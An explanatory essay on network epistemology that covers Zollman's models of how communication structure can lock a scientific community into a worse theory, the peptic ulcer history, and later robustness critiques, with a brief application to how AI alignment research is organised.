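# Network epistemology and transient diversity: can too much shared information lock a research community into the wrong theory?

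## Why a scientific community needs disagreement for a while

Network epistemology is the study of how patterns of communication affect what people come to believe. Applied to science, it is the study of who sees whose results and whether the community ends up with the right theory. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all work on it. Much of the work uses agent-based models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes these as computer simulations of individual agents that let researchers study what emerges at the level of the community. Simulation is popular because researchers can't change who communicates with whom among thousands of scientists and observe the results.

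The field's best-known claim is that researchers can share too much information, because people who all see the same unlucky results may all give up on a good theory at once. But Kevin Zollman, the Carnegie Mellon University philosopher who made the claim famous, writes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that even the question of whether more connections are good or bad has no unequivocal answer.

### The peptic ulcer case

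Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. The medical community took about a century to accept that their major cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Zollman based his 2010 argument for temporary disagreement on that delay.

In his telling, two explanations for ulcers appeared in the 1870s, bacteria and excess stomach acid. By 1900 several researchers had seen bacteria in the stomachs of people, dogs, cats and mice, and both theories were still taken seriously. The acid theory gained support from 1915, when doctors found that antacids relieved the symptoms. Then in 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined biopsies from more than a thousand people, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier observers had seen contamination. Researchers dropped the bacterial theory and worked on acid for the next three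 decades. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports with success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him.

Palmer had used the wrong stain. Pathologists stain tissue to make its parts visible, and he chose hematoxylin and eosin. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, call this stain excellent for displaying the structure of tissue, but it shows this bacterium poorly. Silver would have shown it well, and syphilis researchers already used silver routinely to find spiral bacteria.

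Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, did use a silver stain. *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis* (Warren and Marshall, 1983), a pair of letters to *The Lancet*, reported that he had found curved bacteria in 135 biopsy specimens over three years, and in about half of the hospital's routine stomach biopsies. His colleague Barry Marshall asked in the second letter why nobody had seen them before, but earlier researchers had. In 1938, a researcher found spiral bacteria in 43% of 242 stomachs examined after death, but most of the tissue had decayed too far for him to draw conclusions. In 1940, two others found them in 37% of 35 surgical specimens and took them for harmless opportunists that settle near existing ulcers.

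A year later, Marshall and Warren published a larger study, *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis and peptic ulceration* (1984). They took biopsies from 100 consecutive patients and found the bacteria in 58 of them, including almost all those with ulcers. Other groups repeated the work, doctors began curing ulcers with antibiotics, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

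The story interests Zollman because nobody in it needs to have behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and looked careful, while the reports on the other side were small and scattered. If the acid theory had been true, everyone who followed Palmer would have deserved praise. Zollman therefore placed the fault in the community. Palmer's study reached and convinced so many people that too few were left to check it, and it might have done less harm if fewer people had read it.

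### Did Palmer really end the research?

The story is probably wrong. It requires that bacterial research was still going in 1953, but Palmer seems to have refuted a theory that hardly anyone was working on. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the text of 162 of the English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcer that the medical database PubMed lists for 1943 to 1953. They looked for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochete was the usual name for the spiral organisms) and read each passage they found. Four papers mention bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, three of them only in passing, while 145 contain the string "acid".

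Radomski and colleagues give several reasons why the bacterial theory of ulcers had already faded. Edward Rosenow, its best-known champion early in the century, blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils. Other laboratories could not reproduce his results, and his remedy of removing every infected site was dangerous and impractical. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid could produce ulcers on its own, and from 1943 he treated patients by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which worked fairly well. During the Second World War ulcers became more common among troops, and many doctors blamed stress. By 1950 some researchers thought that ulcers had many causes acting together, so they did not see themselves as choosing between acid and bacteria.

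The search covers only one database and one language, so it would miss an active bacterial research programme published in German or Japanese journals. The citation records of the period are also too sparse to show how many people relied on Palmer. But four papers out of 162 is a very low count, and defenders of the traditional story would have to find a lot of missing research to support it.

Šešelja and Straßer draw the opposite lesson from Zollman's, that the problem seems to have been too little communication, though they grant that their reading needs more historical work. The 1940 study had stressed the importance of silver staining, and Palmer cited it. The warning had been in print for fourteen years, but the people who needed it either did not see it or did not act on it. Radomski and colleagues make the more general point that a flawed study that circulates widely also reaches more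 people who might spot the flaw.

There is also no obvious replacement for the ulcer case. A good historical example would need a community that pursued the better theory, then abandoned it, mainly because misleading results had spread. Resistance to Mendel's genetics and resistance to continental drift are possible examples, but Radomski and colleagues do not think either meets the last condition. Scientists who disagree usually keep disagreeing, which results in a controversy.

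The ulcer case illustrates how neglect of a theory can cut off the evidence for it, though it does not show that heavy communication did damage. As Marshall's letter pointed out, hospitals did not routinely use a silver stain on stomach biopsies, so pathologists overlooked bacteria in a large share of their specimens. Only someone who took the bacterial theory seriously had much reason to order the stain that would have supported it. This was true whether the neglect began with Palmer, with Rosenow's failures or with the success of surgery.

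### Kuhn's puzzle

The obvious remedy is for somebody to keep working on the theory that currently looks worse, but it is less clear why a reasonable scientist would do so.

Thomas Kuhn argued from the history of science, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), that proof cannot settle the choice between rival theories, and that a scientist who resists a new theory for life need not be violating any scientific standard. Part of his argument is that if a single correct method could identify the best-supported theory from the evidence, every competent researcher with the same evidence would reach the same answer at the same time. The whole community would move to whichever theory was ahead at the time, and nobody would be left to develop the other one.

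If every scientist works on the theory that is currently ahead, the community can neglect a better one, because new theories tend to start out behind. They have few successful applications and many unsolved problems, and it takes years of work by people who believe in them before anyone can judge them fairly. So a community of flawless reasoners could do worse than a community of people who disagree, even though the flawless reasoners all follow the evidence, as scientists are usually advised to do.

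Kuhn thought that scientists all value accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently, so they can disagree without anyone being irrational. Other philosophers kept a common standard and explained disagreement by ambition, since a researcher who wants credit for a discovery may prefer the theory that fewer people are working on. Zollman also kept a common standard but dropped the assumption that everyone has the same evidence.

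### Choosing what to test

To make this precise, modellers describe research with a model borrowed from statistics, in which people learn only about what they try.

*Exploration* means trying an option to learn about it, and *exploitation* means using the option that looks best now. A doctor with two drugs explores when she gives some patients the less familiar one to see how they do, and exploits when she gives everyone her current favourite. She cannot do both with the same patient unless she is undecided between the drugs.

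A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice among options with unknown success rates, where an option's success rate can be learned only from someone trying it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, and each option is called an *arm*. In the doctor's case, the arms are the two drugs. In science, an arm is a theory, method or research approach, and pulling it means running an experiment or attempting an application.

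Zollman explains that bandit problems are harder when the payoffs of the options are close together or vary a lot from one try to the next. If one drug cures 90% of patients and another cures 20%, a few dozen cases are enough to show which is better, but it takes tens of thousands if the rates are 51% and 50%.

Suppose drug A really cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 50%. Doctors try each on ten people. By bad luck, A cures only four, while B cures five, so everyone starts prescribing B. Results from hundreds more patients confirm that B cures about half, which is still better than A's recorded 40%. A's record never improves because nobody prescribes it anymore.

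This state, in which everyone has dropped the better option and no new evidence about it arrives, is called *lock-in*. It arises because people who overrate an option keep using it and are corrected by experience, while those who underrate it stop using it and so never get the evidence that would correct them.

### Who sees whose results

The other half of the model is the *network*, which consists of the researchers and the links between them. A *link* joins two researchers who see each other's results. In the simplest models, researchers share only their own results, not those they heard about from others.

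The *density* of a network is the share of possible links that exist. Six doctors form 15 possible pairs, so a network with six links among them has a density of 6/15, or 0.4.

In a *complete network*, everyone sees everyone else's results, so the density is 1. A small laboratory where everyone attends every meeting comes close. A *cycle* is a ring in which each researcher sees only two neighbours' results. A cycle of six doctors has six links. A cycle of a hundred doctors has a density of only about 2%, because each doctor still has two neighbours while the number of possible pairs has grown to 4,950.

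A *wheel* is a cycle with one member who is also connected to everyone. For example, research groups might each talk to two others while all of them follow one eminent professor. The professor is a *hub*, meaning a researcher, team or manager with far more links or influence than the others. Palmer is a hub in the traditional ulcer story.

The two-drug example shows why the shape of a network might matter. In a complete network, all six doctors immediately learn of A's unlucky run of four cures in ten, and all six may stop prescribing it. In a cycle, only two colleagues hear directly from the doctor who had that run. The other three keep relying on results from their own patients and their neighbours, and if some of them are prescribing A, they continue to produce evidence about it. However, good results also spread more slowly in a cycle.

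A scientific community needs *transient diversity*, a period in which its members pursue rival theories long enough to test them but not so long that they never agree. The six doctors would have it if they split between A and B until each drug had a long record, and then all settled on A. They would miss it if they switched to B after ten patients, or if they were still split twenty years later, with half their patients on the worse drug.

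### Why ask this about AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It has several rival approaches and no agreed way to rank them. Some researchers train models on human judgements of their behaviour, some try to read what goes on inside a model, and others build monitors to catch models misbehaving. Competing companies now do much of this work, alongside universities and independent groups, and the companies do not share everything with each other. Some people have proposed merging the leading efforts into a *unified lab*, one organization that would do the frontier AI development and alignment work now spread over several. Its staff could see all of each other's results, which would spare them a lot of duplicated effort and spread good ideas quickly. It would also bring the field closer to a complete network, quite possibly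 with whoever sets the research agenda as a hub. If an alignment approach had a bad first year, all its researchers could then leave it in the same month, and no rival company would still be working on it to find out that the decision was a mistake.

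## How full sharing of results can lead a community to the worse theory

The last section's example showed that an unlucky batch of ten patients can end the use of a better drug, but not how often this happens or whether a community that shares less would escape it. To find out, Zollman needed a model he could run thousands of times on different networks, and he took one from economics. In *Learning from Neighbours*, the economists Bala and Goyal (1998) had studied people who choose repeatedly between options of unknown value and watch how their neighbours fare, typically farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop.

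### The Bala–Goyal model

There are two arms. Arm A is the established method, and everyone knows that it succeeds half the time. Arm B is new. Its success rate is either slightly above one half or slightly below it, and nobody knows which. Modellers write the two possible rates as 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small number that everyone knows. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, offer a way to remember the labels: A is "All right" and B is "Better", since the interesting runs are those in which B really is better. (In the earlier example of the six doctors, drug A was the better one.)

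Each researcher has a belief about B, which is a number between 0 and 1. A belief of 0.8 means that she gives B an 80% chance of being the better arm. The model then repeats four steps:

1. Each researcher picks the arm that looks better to her, which is B if her belief is above 0.5 and A otherwise.
2. She tries that arm n times and counts the successes.
3. She shows her results to her neighbours in the network and sees theirs.
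4. She revises her belief in the light of every trial of B that she has seen, her own included.

For the last step she uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A belief of 0.75 is the same as odds of 3 to 1 in favour of B, or simply 3. To update, she multiplies her odds by the number of times likelier the evidence is if B is better than if B is worse. A success is (0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε) times likelier if B is better, so each success multiplies her odds by that factor. Each failure divides them by the same factor, so a success and a failure cancel out. If she sees s successes in n trials, the surplus of successes over failures is s − (n − s), or 2s − n, which gives:

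posterior odds = prior odds × [(0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)]^(2s − n)

Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, print an equivalent formula for the belief itself.

Suppose ε is 0.1, so that B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time. The factor is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Six successes in ten trials are a surplus of two successes over failures, which multiplies the odds by 2.25 and raises an undecided researcher's credence from 0.5 to about 0.69. Four successes in ten would lower it to about 0.31. Because only the surplus counts, 501 successes in 1,000 trials would persuade her as much as six in ten.

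The researchers in this model are simpler than real ones in two ways. They are short-sighted, always exploiting and never exploring. They also infer nothing from their neighbours' choices, although a colleague who sticks with B may well have seen good results from somebody else. Bala and Goyal (1996) explain in *Learning from Neighbors*, the working paper behind the article, that they made these simplifications to keep the mathematics manageable. Fully rational agents would experiment strategically and would also have to work out what everybody else knew.

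### Four researchers and two disappointing results

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) introduces the problem with four medical researchers, here called Ann, Ben, Clara and Dora. They have a well-understood treatment and a new one that might be better or worse. They assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively, to the new treatment being better, so Clara and Dora test it while Ann and Ben stay with the old one.

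The new treatment is better, but Clara and Dora each get a mildly disappointing result. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, the same as a single failed trial if ε were 0.1. Each result therefore multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the two together multiply them by four ninths.

When the four meet and share everything, Dora's odds fall from 1.94 to 0.86, a belief of 0.4632. She had been the most hopeful of them, and now even she thinks the old treatment is probably better, so nobody tries the new one again. The chance that both results would come out badly was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so this didn't take extraordinary luck.

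If Dora had seen only her own result, her belief would have been above one half, so she would have run another round of experiments, which might have corrected the error. Zollman prints her belief in that case as 0.5621, but the correct value from his figures is 0.564.

A small network can produce this outcome. Suppose the four researchers form a ring in the order Ann, Clara, Ben, Dora, so that Clara and Dora are opposite each other and don't see each other's results. The table compares the two arrangements after the same two disappointing results.

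| Researcher | Starting belief | Belief if everyone shares | Belief in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.33 | 0.1796 | 0.1796 |
| Ben | 0.49 | 0.2992 | 0.2992 |
| Clara | 0.51 | 0.3163 | 0.410 |
| Dora | 0.66 | 0.4632 | 0.564 |

In the ring, Dora keeps testing the new treatment alone. If each further result is a single trial with a 60% chance of success, she has about one chance in three of never giving up. Otherwise she quits after poor results. If her results are good, Ben joins her once he has seen three more successes than failures, and Clara then starts to hear about the new treatment from him. The better treatment therefore has about one chance in three in the ring, compared with none under full sharing.

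But suppose Dora's first result had been good and Clara's bad. With full sharing, the two results cancel and both women continue. In the ring, Clara sees only her own bad result and quits, so fewer people test the new treatment than under full sharing. Zollman warns against drawing a general lesson from his example, and this case shows one reason not to. Sharing spreads misleading results, but it also spreads results that correct them, and one example can't show which happens more often.

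### Why the evidence stops

The four researchers are now locked into the old treatment. According to Zollman, this is because they get evidence only about the treatment they choose and already know how well the old one works, so no later result can raise their opinion of the new one.

The researchers can recover if either feature is removed. Suppose a hospital in another city gives the new treatment to ten patients every month and publishes the results, whatever the four researchers believe. If the treatment really cures 60% of patients, the hospital reports six successes and four failures in an average month, a surplus of two. Ann, the most sceptical researcher, would change her mind after a surplus of four, which she could expect to see in about two months. Bad months would delay this but not prevent it, because the average surplus grows in proportion to the number of patients, while the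 random scatter around it grows only with the square root of that number. The researchers would then have no reason to hide results from each other. They could also recover if work on the old treatment revealed how good the new one was.

The trap also depends on researchers being short-sighted. At a belief of 0.4632, and with possible success rates of 60% and 40%, Dora expects the new treatment to cure about 49.3% of her patients, against 50% for the old one. She gives up all chance of learning about a treatment that might cure ten more patients in a hundred to avoid an expected loss of less than one. A researcher who cared about future patients would probably run a few more trials. She might also hope that a colleague would run them instead, and if all four hoped for that, nobody would. James Owen Weatherall, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, notes in his 2025 lecture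 *Introduction to Network Epistemology* that lock-in does not occur if agents sometimes try the other option, even by accident.

In this model, a community can make a permanent mistake only by abandoning the new method, B, when B is better, because people who overrate B discover their mistake by using it. Zollman confirms that his communities always settle on A when A is better. The success rates in his simulations apply only to cases where the new method is better, so they would overstate how often a community goes wrong if many new methods are worse than the old ones.

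### What a complete network does to everyone's beliefs

A simple calculation shows why a complete network is vulnerable. Suppose a researcher works alone and starts with a belief c, above one half, that B is better. If B is worse, she will certainly stop testing it eventually. If B is better, she may still stop, with probability f.

She quits when her belief falls to one half. If her starting belief was well calibrated, a later belief of one half should be right half the time, so she must quit wrongly as often as she quits rightly. The chance that she quits rightly is 1 − c, the probability that B was worse all along. The chance that she quits wrongly is c × f. Setting the two equal gives:

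f = (1 − c)/c

If one batch of results can push her belief well below one half, f is somewhat lower than this. A lone researcher who starts with a belief of 0.66 therefore abandons a better arm up to 52% of the time. That limit falls to 11% for a starting belief of 0.9 and 1% for 0.99. Anyone who starts below one half never tries B. If starting beliefs are random, a lone researcher misses the better arm a little under 70% of the time, which fits Weatherall's statement that single agents fail in more than half of cases.

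In a complete network everyone sees the same results, so each round multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, and whoever starts out most confident in B remains the most confident. She is the last to stop testing B, and once she stops, no one is testing it. Having several people still helps a lot, because the most confident of six people is usually quite confident. With six random starting beliefs, the chance of abandoning B, the better arm, falls to a little under one in five.

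In a sparse network, people see different results, so someone who was lukewarm about B at the start can become its strongest supporter because her neighbours had good results. Bala and Goyal turned this into a theorem about locally independent agents, who have no neighbours in common and do not see each other's results. If k such agents each start out confident enough to have at least a chance λ (lambda) of staying with the best arm forever, the chance that all k fail to do so is at most (1 − λ)^k. With λ at one third, this bound is 67% for one agent and 13% for five. A complete network can contain at most one locally independent agent, however many people belong to it.

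One survivor is enough because Bala and Goyal also proved that everyone ends up with the same payoff in the long run, as long as a chain of links connects every pair of people. Someone who keeps seeing a neighbour do better with B will eventually learn to use B herself, and then her other neighbours will learn it from her. So a community in this model always agrees in the end, but not necessarily on the better arm.

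Any finite community can settle on the worse theory. However confident its members are, enough failures in a row would convince them all to abandon the better theory, and there is always some chance that everyone has such a run at the same time. But when Bala and Goyal simulated communities arranged in a ring, the probability of settling on the worse theory fell almost exponentially with the number of people. They also proved that adding a few people whom everybody observes, a so-called royal family, can lead even an infinite community to the worse theory.

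### The simulations

To study communities of realistic size, Zollman ran simulations in which B was the better arm and each researcher started with a random belief. Every run ended in either failure or success. A run failed when everyone was using A, since no new evidence about B could then arrive. It succeeded when everyone's belief in B was above 0.9999, which made a reversal too unlikely to matter.

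He first compared the cycle, the wheel and the complete network, with communities of up to about ten researchers and 10,000 runs for each setting. At every size he tried, communities connected in a cycle found the better arm most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, but the cycle also took the longest.

The learning problem was very hard. According to Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Zollman set the success rates at 0.5 for A and 0.501 for B, with 1,000 trials per researcher in each round. A batch of 1,000 trials of B produces 501 successes on average, but the count typically differs from that by about 16. About 46% of batches therefore contain more failures than successes, even though B is better. A typical batch changes the odds that B is better by about 13%, but that is enough to change the choice of a researcher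 whose belief is near one half.

Three networks are a small sample, and they differ in several ways at once. The wheel has more links than the cycle, but it also has a hub, so either difference could explain why it did worse. Zollman therefore tested every possible pattern of links in groups of three to six researchers, running each pattern 10,000 times. He counted networks as the same if they differed only in which researcher occupied which position.

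Density was the best single predictor of success among the common measures of a network's shape, and denser networks did worse. Success rates among networks of six ranged from roughly 80% to 90%. The only other measure that improved the prediction much was the clustering coefficient, the extent to which a person's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, and more clustered networks also did worse. In four of the five most reliable networks of six, removing any one link would have split the community in two. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference, so Zollman attributed the wheel's poor performance to its extra links rather than its hub.

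To see how density reduced reliability, he compared 100 runs of the complete network of six with 100 runs of the most reliable network of six. After a disappointing round of results for B, about four times as many people switched arms in the complete network. He also looked at moments when only one person was still using B. In the complete network, that person was almost three times as likely to have stopped by the next round, with nobody else taking up B. Both networks had only one new batch of evidence about B at such moments, so the evidence already received must explain the difference. That earlier evidence had left people in the complete network with beliefs closer to one half, where one more bad batch could make them abandon B.

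A hundred runs is a small sample, especially for an event as specific as having one user of B left. But the result is what one would expect from the arithmetic of shared evidence, and the success rates come from far more runs. Zollman warns readers not to take those rates too seriously, because they depend on the payoffs he chose. He emphasizes how the networks rank against each other.

### When both arms are uncertain

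The people in the Bala–Goyal model are certain that A succeeds half the time and that B has one of exactly two success rates. A doctor with a new drug usually knows much less. Zollman dropped both assumptions in a second version of the model, which he published in 2010 together with the ulcer story.

In this version nobody knows the success rate of either arm, and any rate between 0 and 1 is possible. Each researcher has a *beta distribution* for each arm, a curve that shows how plausible she finds each possible success rate. Two numbers, α (alpha) and β (beta), determine the curve and work roughly like tallies of past successes and failures. Her estimate of the success rate is α/(α + β). After s successes in n trials, she adds s to α and n − s to β. For example, a researcher with α = 3 and β = 1 expects an arm to succeed 75% of the time. If it succeeds in only four of ten trials, her tallies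 become 7 and 7 and her estimate drops to 50%.

Zollman gave each researcher random starting tallies between 0 and 4 for each arm. He set the real success rates at 0.5 and 0.499 and had each researcher run 1,000 trials per round. After 10,000 rounds, he checked whether the whole community was using the better arm.

Starting tallies this small hardly matter once results arrive, although Zollman found that much stronger starting beliefs change the outcome. After one round in a complete network where people have tried both arms, everyone has almost the same estimate of each. Almost everyone then moves to the arm that happened to do better, so the estimate of the other arm stays where it was.

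Sometimes the community can recover from a wrong choice, because people now learn about an arm by using it. Suppose everyone has moved to the worse arm after it had a lucky start. As they keep using it, their estimate of it falls towards its real rate of 49.9%. They will switch back if their old estimate of the better arm was higher than that, but if it was lower, they are likely to stay for good. Because the real rates are so close, very little bad luck is needed to leave that estimate too low. Even after 5,000 trials of the better arm, there is about a 44% chance that its observed success rate is below 49.9%.

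The networks ranked in the same order as before, with the cycle first, the wheel second and the complete network last. Zollman also repeated his search of all networks with up to six researchers, and the denser ones again did worse on average. Weatherall describes the results of the two versions as broadly similar.

This agreement answers one objection to the first model, that its result might depend on having one perfectly understood arm. Other objections remain, because the second model has the same short-sighted researchers, large batches and tiny gap between the arms. Both models also keep each arm's success rate fixed, whereas a real theory may become easier to apply after its first successes, or run out of problems it can solve. Zollman said in 2007 that the size of the gap made no difference to the order of the three networks, a claim that Rosenstock and colleagues later tested over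 a much wider range of gaps.

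## When less communication helps and when it only slows inquiry

The simulated researchers in Zollman's first model had to tell a success rate of 50.1% from one of 50%, and few real choices are that close. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model on easier problems to see whether sparse networks would still do better.

They varied B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the batch size from 1 to 6,000 trials, and the community size from 4 to 100 researchers. For each setting they ran at least 10,000 simulations and checked how often the community settled on B, the better arm. They compared only the cycle and the complete network, and used the term *Zollman effect* for how much more often a sparse network reaches the right answer than a complete one.

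With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the effect is under two percentage points when B succeeds 51% of the time. From 52.5% upwards it is zero, because both communities find the better arm almost every time, though the cycle takes longer. The effect also shrinks as batches get larger and, in larger communities, as more researchers join. At Zollman's own success rates, a community of 100 settles on the better arm in 99.12% of runs with full sharing and in 100% of runs in a cycle. Rosenstock and colleagues tested a smaller range of settings in the version where both arms are uncertain and found similar results.

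Zollman may still be right that the gap never changes how the networks rank, since the complete network never came out ahead in these simulations. But over most of the range, any advantage the cycle has is too small to detect in 10,000 runs.

### How often a batch misleads

Counting misleading batches is the easiest way to see why. A batch is misleading if it has more failures than successes even though B is better. The table shows the chance of this for one batch of 1,000 trials and for five such batches combined. In a complete network of ten, each member sees about five batches in the first round, because about half the members start out favouring B.

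| B's success rate | One batch misleads | Five pooled batches mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | 44% |
| 0.51 | 25% | 8% |
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.02% |
| 0.55 | under 0.1% | practically never |

When the better theory's success rate is 0.501, pooling results hardly helps. The community's combined first-round results are often misleading, so it is useful to have someone who has not seen them. At 0.525, about one researcher in twenty gets a misleading batch, but in a complete network she also sees four other batches, and the five together mislead in only about one round in 5,000. Sharing therefore corrects the error that a sparse network would have kept from spreading.

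At 0.51, the pooled batches still mislead 8% of the time, but the effect is under two points. A misleading round does lasting damage only if it changes the mind of the most confident person in the community, and most misleading rounds are not bad enough to do that.

Batch size works the same way. If B succeeds 51% of the time, a batch of 100 trials is misleading 38% of the time, and a batch of 10,000 only 2%. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that researchers who work in small batches need about the same total number of trials to learn which arm is better. But they reconsider their choice more often, and each time they might quit too early.

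The effect of community size follows from the formula in the last section. A complete network abandons the better arm with a probability of at most (1 − c)/c, where c is the belief of its most confident member. Averaged over random starting beliefs, this bound is about 1/(N − 1) for a community of N people, or 11% for ten people and 1% for a hundred. The simulated failure rate for a hundred people was 0.88%. In a community that large, someone nearly always starts out almost certain of B, so a cycle can lower the failure rate very little.

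The effect depends on how much a researcher learns before she reconsiders, so it does not require a tiny gap between the arms. The amount she learns grows with the size of the batch and with the square of the gap. Ten trials of a drug that cures 60% of patients are about as informative as 1,000 trials of one that cures 51%. If each doctor treated only one patient before reconsidering, the 60% drug would be about as hard to judge as the 51% drug in batches of 100, where the effect is larger than two points. Full sharing could therefore also lead a community to reject a much better theory, provided that evidence about it arrives in small pieces and people react to every piece.

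The effect appears in only a small range of model settings, but that doesn't show that it is rare in science. Nobody knows how often real research problems fall in that range, and the controversies that last long enough to interest philosophers are probably harder than average. Mistakes at Zollman's own settings do little harm, however, since a community locked into the worse arm loses one success in a thousand trials.

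### Keeping the diversity, dropping the advice

Rosenstock and colleagues think that models like Zollman's provide "how-potentially" stories, which direct attention to something that might happen in real communities. Such a story is a reason to investigate further, and the reason is stronger if the result survives changes to the model or if the conditions it needs are known to hold somewhere. Neither is true of Zollman's result, so they are less confident that heavy communication often harms real science. In their January 2016 preprint, they argued more bluntly that advice should be based only on robust results, and they called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation".

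They still accept Zollman's conclusion that a community needs transient diversity to do well, which holds in all the models they discuss. But they reject cutting communication to get it, because the effect appears when good data are scarce, and a researcher who hears from fewer colleagues has even less data. They would rather have some researchers keep investigating both theories (discussed in the next section) or have the field demand more evidence before it accepts or rejects a theory. Both remedies let everyone use all the available data.

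### Researchers who behave differently

Modelers can test the result by making the problem easier or by changing how the simulated researchers act and learn. In Zollman's model, researchers abandon a theory as soon as it falls behind and learn nothing about the theory they are not using.

In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) rebuilt Zollman's 2010 model to make its researchers less artificial. They let success rates change over time, and they let researchers criticize each other's work and treat two theories as equally promising when the difference was small. They also gave researchers "rational inertia", a reluctance to leave a theory as soon as it falls behind. They concluded that the effect of connectedness depends heavily on the context.

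Inertia, or caution about abandoning a theory, turned out to be especially important. In *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, Šešelja (2022) reports that with cautious researchers, the cycle is no longer better than the complete network, even when the inquiry is difficult. Criticism without caution did not have this effect. This makes sense, because if Dora, the most hopeful of the four medical researchers, had waited a few more rounds before giving up on the new treatment, she would still have been testing it when its results improved.

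Other changes reverse the result. In a variant by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes explore by trying the option that looks worse. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran it with groups of eight, the cycle did better if researchers explored 5% of the time, and the complete network did better if they explored 35% of the time. Because exploration keeps evidence coming in even after bad luck, full sharing mostly just spreads it faster. Both differences again shrank when the better option was more clearly better.

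Zollman himself found a second reversal in communities whose members start with very strong beliefs. Frey and Šešelja, in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, trace it to his decision to stop each simulation after a fixed number of rounds. Given enough time, these stubborn communities find the better theory in every network. The complete network looks more accurate only because communities in it find that theory sooner.

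The effect survives some large changes to the model. It appeared when Zollman made both arms uncertain. Šešelja notes that models of search on rugged landscapes (explained in a later section) also favour sparse networks on hard problems. In those models too, people who settle on one solution usually learn little about the others.

### When researchers exchange arguments

Real scientists learn about rival theories while working on their own theories, often because a rival has criticized them. *Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) presents a model based on this kind of exchange.

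The model has three theories instead of two arms, and each theory is a branching tree of 85 arguments. Each argument stands for a hypothesis that takes one researcher 30 working days to investigate fully. As she works on it, she discovers further arguments in her theory and attacks, which are conflicts between arguments in different theories. For example, a study in one programme might show that a study in a rival programme used a faulty method.

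An argument counts as defended if nothing attacks it, or if its own theory contains a defended argument against each attacker. Once a week, each researcher counts the defended arguments she knows of in each theory. She stays with her theory if it has at least 90% as many as the theory with the most, and otherwise she eventually switches. All 85 arguments of the best theory can be defended, but nobody knows that at the start.

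Partial knowledge can mislead a researcher in two ways. She will underrate the best theory if she has heard of an attack on it but not of the reply, and she will overrate a weak theory if she has not heard of the attacks on it.

In Borg and colleagues' model, researchers work in groups of up to five whose members tell each other everything once a week. Each week, each researcher also has a 30%, 50% or 100% chance of sharing recent findings about her own theory with someone in another group, and anyone who receives findings loses a day of research. Borg and colleagues compared "reliable" researchers, who share attacks against their own theory, with "deceptive" ones, who withhold them. Each result comes from 10,000 runs.

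There was no Zollman effect. In communities of up to 20 researchers, the amount of contact between groups made little difference. In communities of 30 or more, more contact between reliable researchers helped, even when a rival theory was nearly as good as the best one. With more contact, these researchers agreed on the best theory more often. They also more often met a weaker standard, that no rival theory has more researchers than the best one.

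At the same level of contact, communities of reliable researchers, who share criticism of their own theories, succeeded noticeably more often than communities of deceptive researchers, who withhold it. More contact still helped large deceptive communities agree on the best theory, but it hardly affected their success by the weaker standard. So contact between groups helps more when researchers also share such criticism.

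Šešelja gives two reasons why communication helps in this model. First, researchers learn about rival theories while working on their own theory, so exploitation already includes some exploration. This removes one of the two conditions for lock-in from the last section, that people get evidence only about the option they choose. Second, researchers need to know many of the arguments to judge a theory correctly, and sparsely connected communities lose too much information.

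But the comparison with Zollman's model is loose. Even the most talkative researchers here contact only one outsider a week, far fewer than in a complete network, and they wait up to ten weekly evaluations before leaving a theory that has fallen behind. This caution might explain the result here, since caution alone can remove the cycle's lead in Zollman's model.

The follow-up *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2019) answers part of this. It included a fully connected community, which did better than two sparser ones. In the argumentation model, caution often made little difference, while the network and the way researchers evaluate theories made a large one. Diversity was associated with success only under specific conditions. This challenges the idea that every successful community needs transient diversity, which Rosenstock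 and colleagues had found in all the models they considered.

### What researchers pass on

Modellers disagree partly because they mean different things by communication. To separate these meanings, Assaad's *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* compares four versions of a group of ten, all given the same evidence. In one version, nobody communicated. In the other three, members either shared their test results, averaged their beliefs with their neighbours', or announced only whether they believed the hypothesis.

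When everyone interpreted the evidence correctly, sharing results worked best. Assaad then gave each member a fixed bias, so that some overvalued the evidence for the hypothesis and others undervalued it. With weak evidence, sharing results now did worse than no communication, because the extra evidence pushed the members who undervalued it further from the truth. Averaging did best, since it cancelled out some of the biases. Bare announcements were the worst in both cases. A few early doubters could convince their neighbours, and the group then kept repeating the same wrong answer until the repetition outweighed the test results.

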